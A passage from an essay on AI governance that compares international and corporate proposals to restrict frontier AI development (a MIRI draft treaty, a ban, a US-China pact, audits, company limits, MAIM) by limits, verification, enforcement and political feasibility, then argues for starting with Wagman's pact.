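| Proposal | Defined limit | Binds states | Covers leading developers | Verification | Consequences | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes, on training and chips | Yes | Yes, if the US and China join | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews | Sanctions, then force | Very low |
| Ban urged by Miotti and Browne | Not until someone defines superintelligence measurably | Yes | Worldwide in aim | Monitoring of chips and data centres | Export controls and sanctions | Low, though a British ban would be easier |
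| Pact proposed by Wagman | Warning signs, without figures so far | Yes in aim | US and China | Enough to make cheating risky | Cheating must cost more than it gains | Low to moderate |
| Audited constraints from Martin and Kelly | On how companies develop and deploy AI | Only if governments adopt them | Depends on which governments do | Company reports and independent audits | Depends on the law | Moderate within one country |
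| Common limits from Pachocki | A suggested measure, no agreed figure | No | OpenAI, with interest from Anthropic | Companies' own figures at first | None yet | Fairly high among some companies |
| MAIM | None | No | Any state that rivals can spy on and reach | Espionage | Severe but unpredictable | Needs no agreement |

Only the MIRI draft clearly passes all five tests on paper, and its verification would still depend on unfinished technology. It also seems the least likely to be signed by either the United States or China. Trump opposes even ordinary regulation of AI, and China would have to let American inspectors approve its training runs. Neither government has publicly acted as if it thinks a catastrophe is likely enough to make holding back worthwhile.

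Wagman's pact looks like the most promising place for the two governments to start. It does not require either to give up its position at once, and it could use existing work: Kaplan's measures for the warning signs, outside assessors to apply them, and the incident channel to share the results. Its brakes would have to be strong enough to stop a training run when it was most valuable, just after the model had shown abilities that no competitor had. If the two sides wrote the MIRI draft's chip register and inspections into the pact from the start, each would have some means of checking that the other had stopped too.
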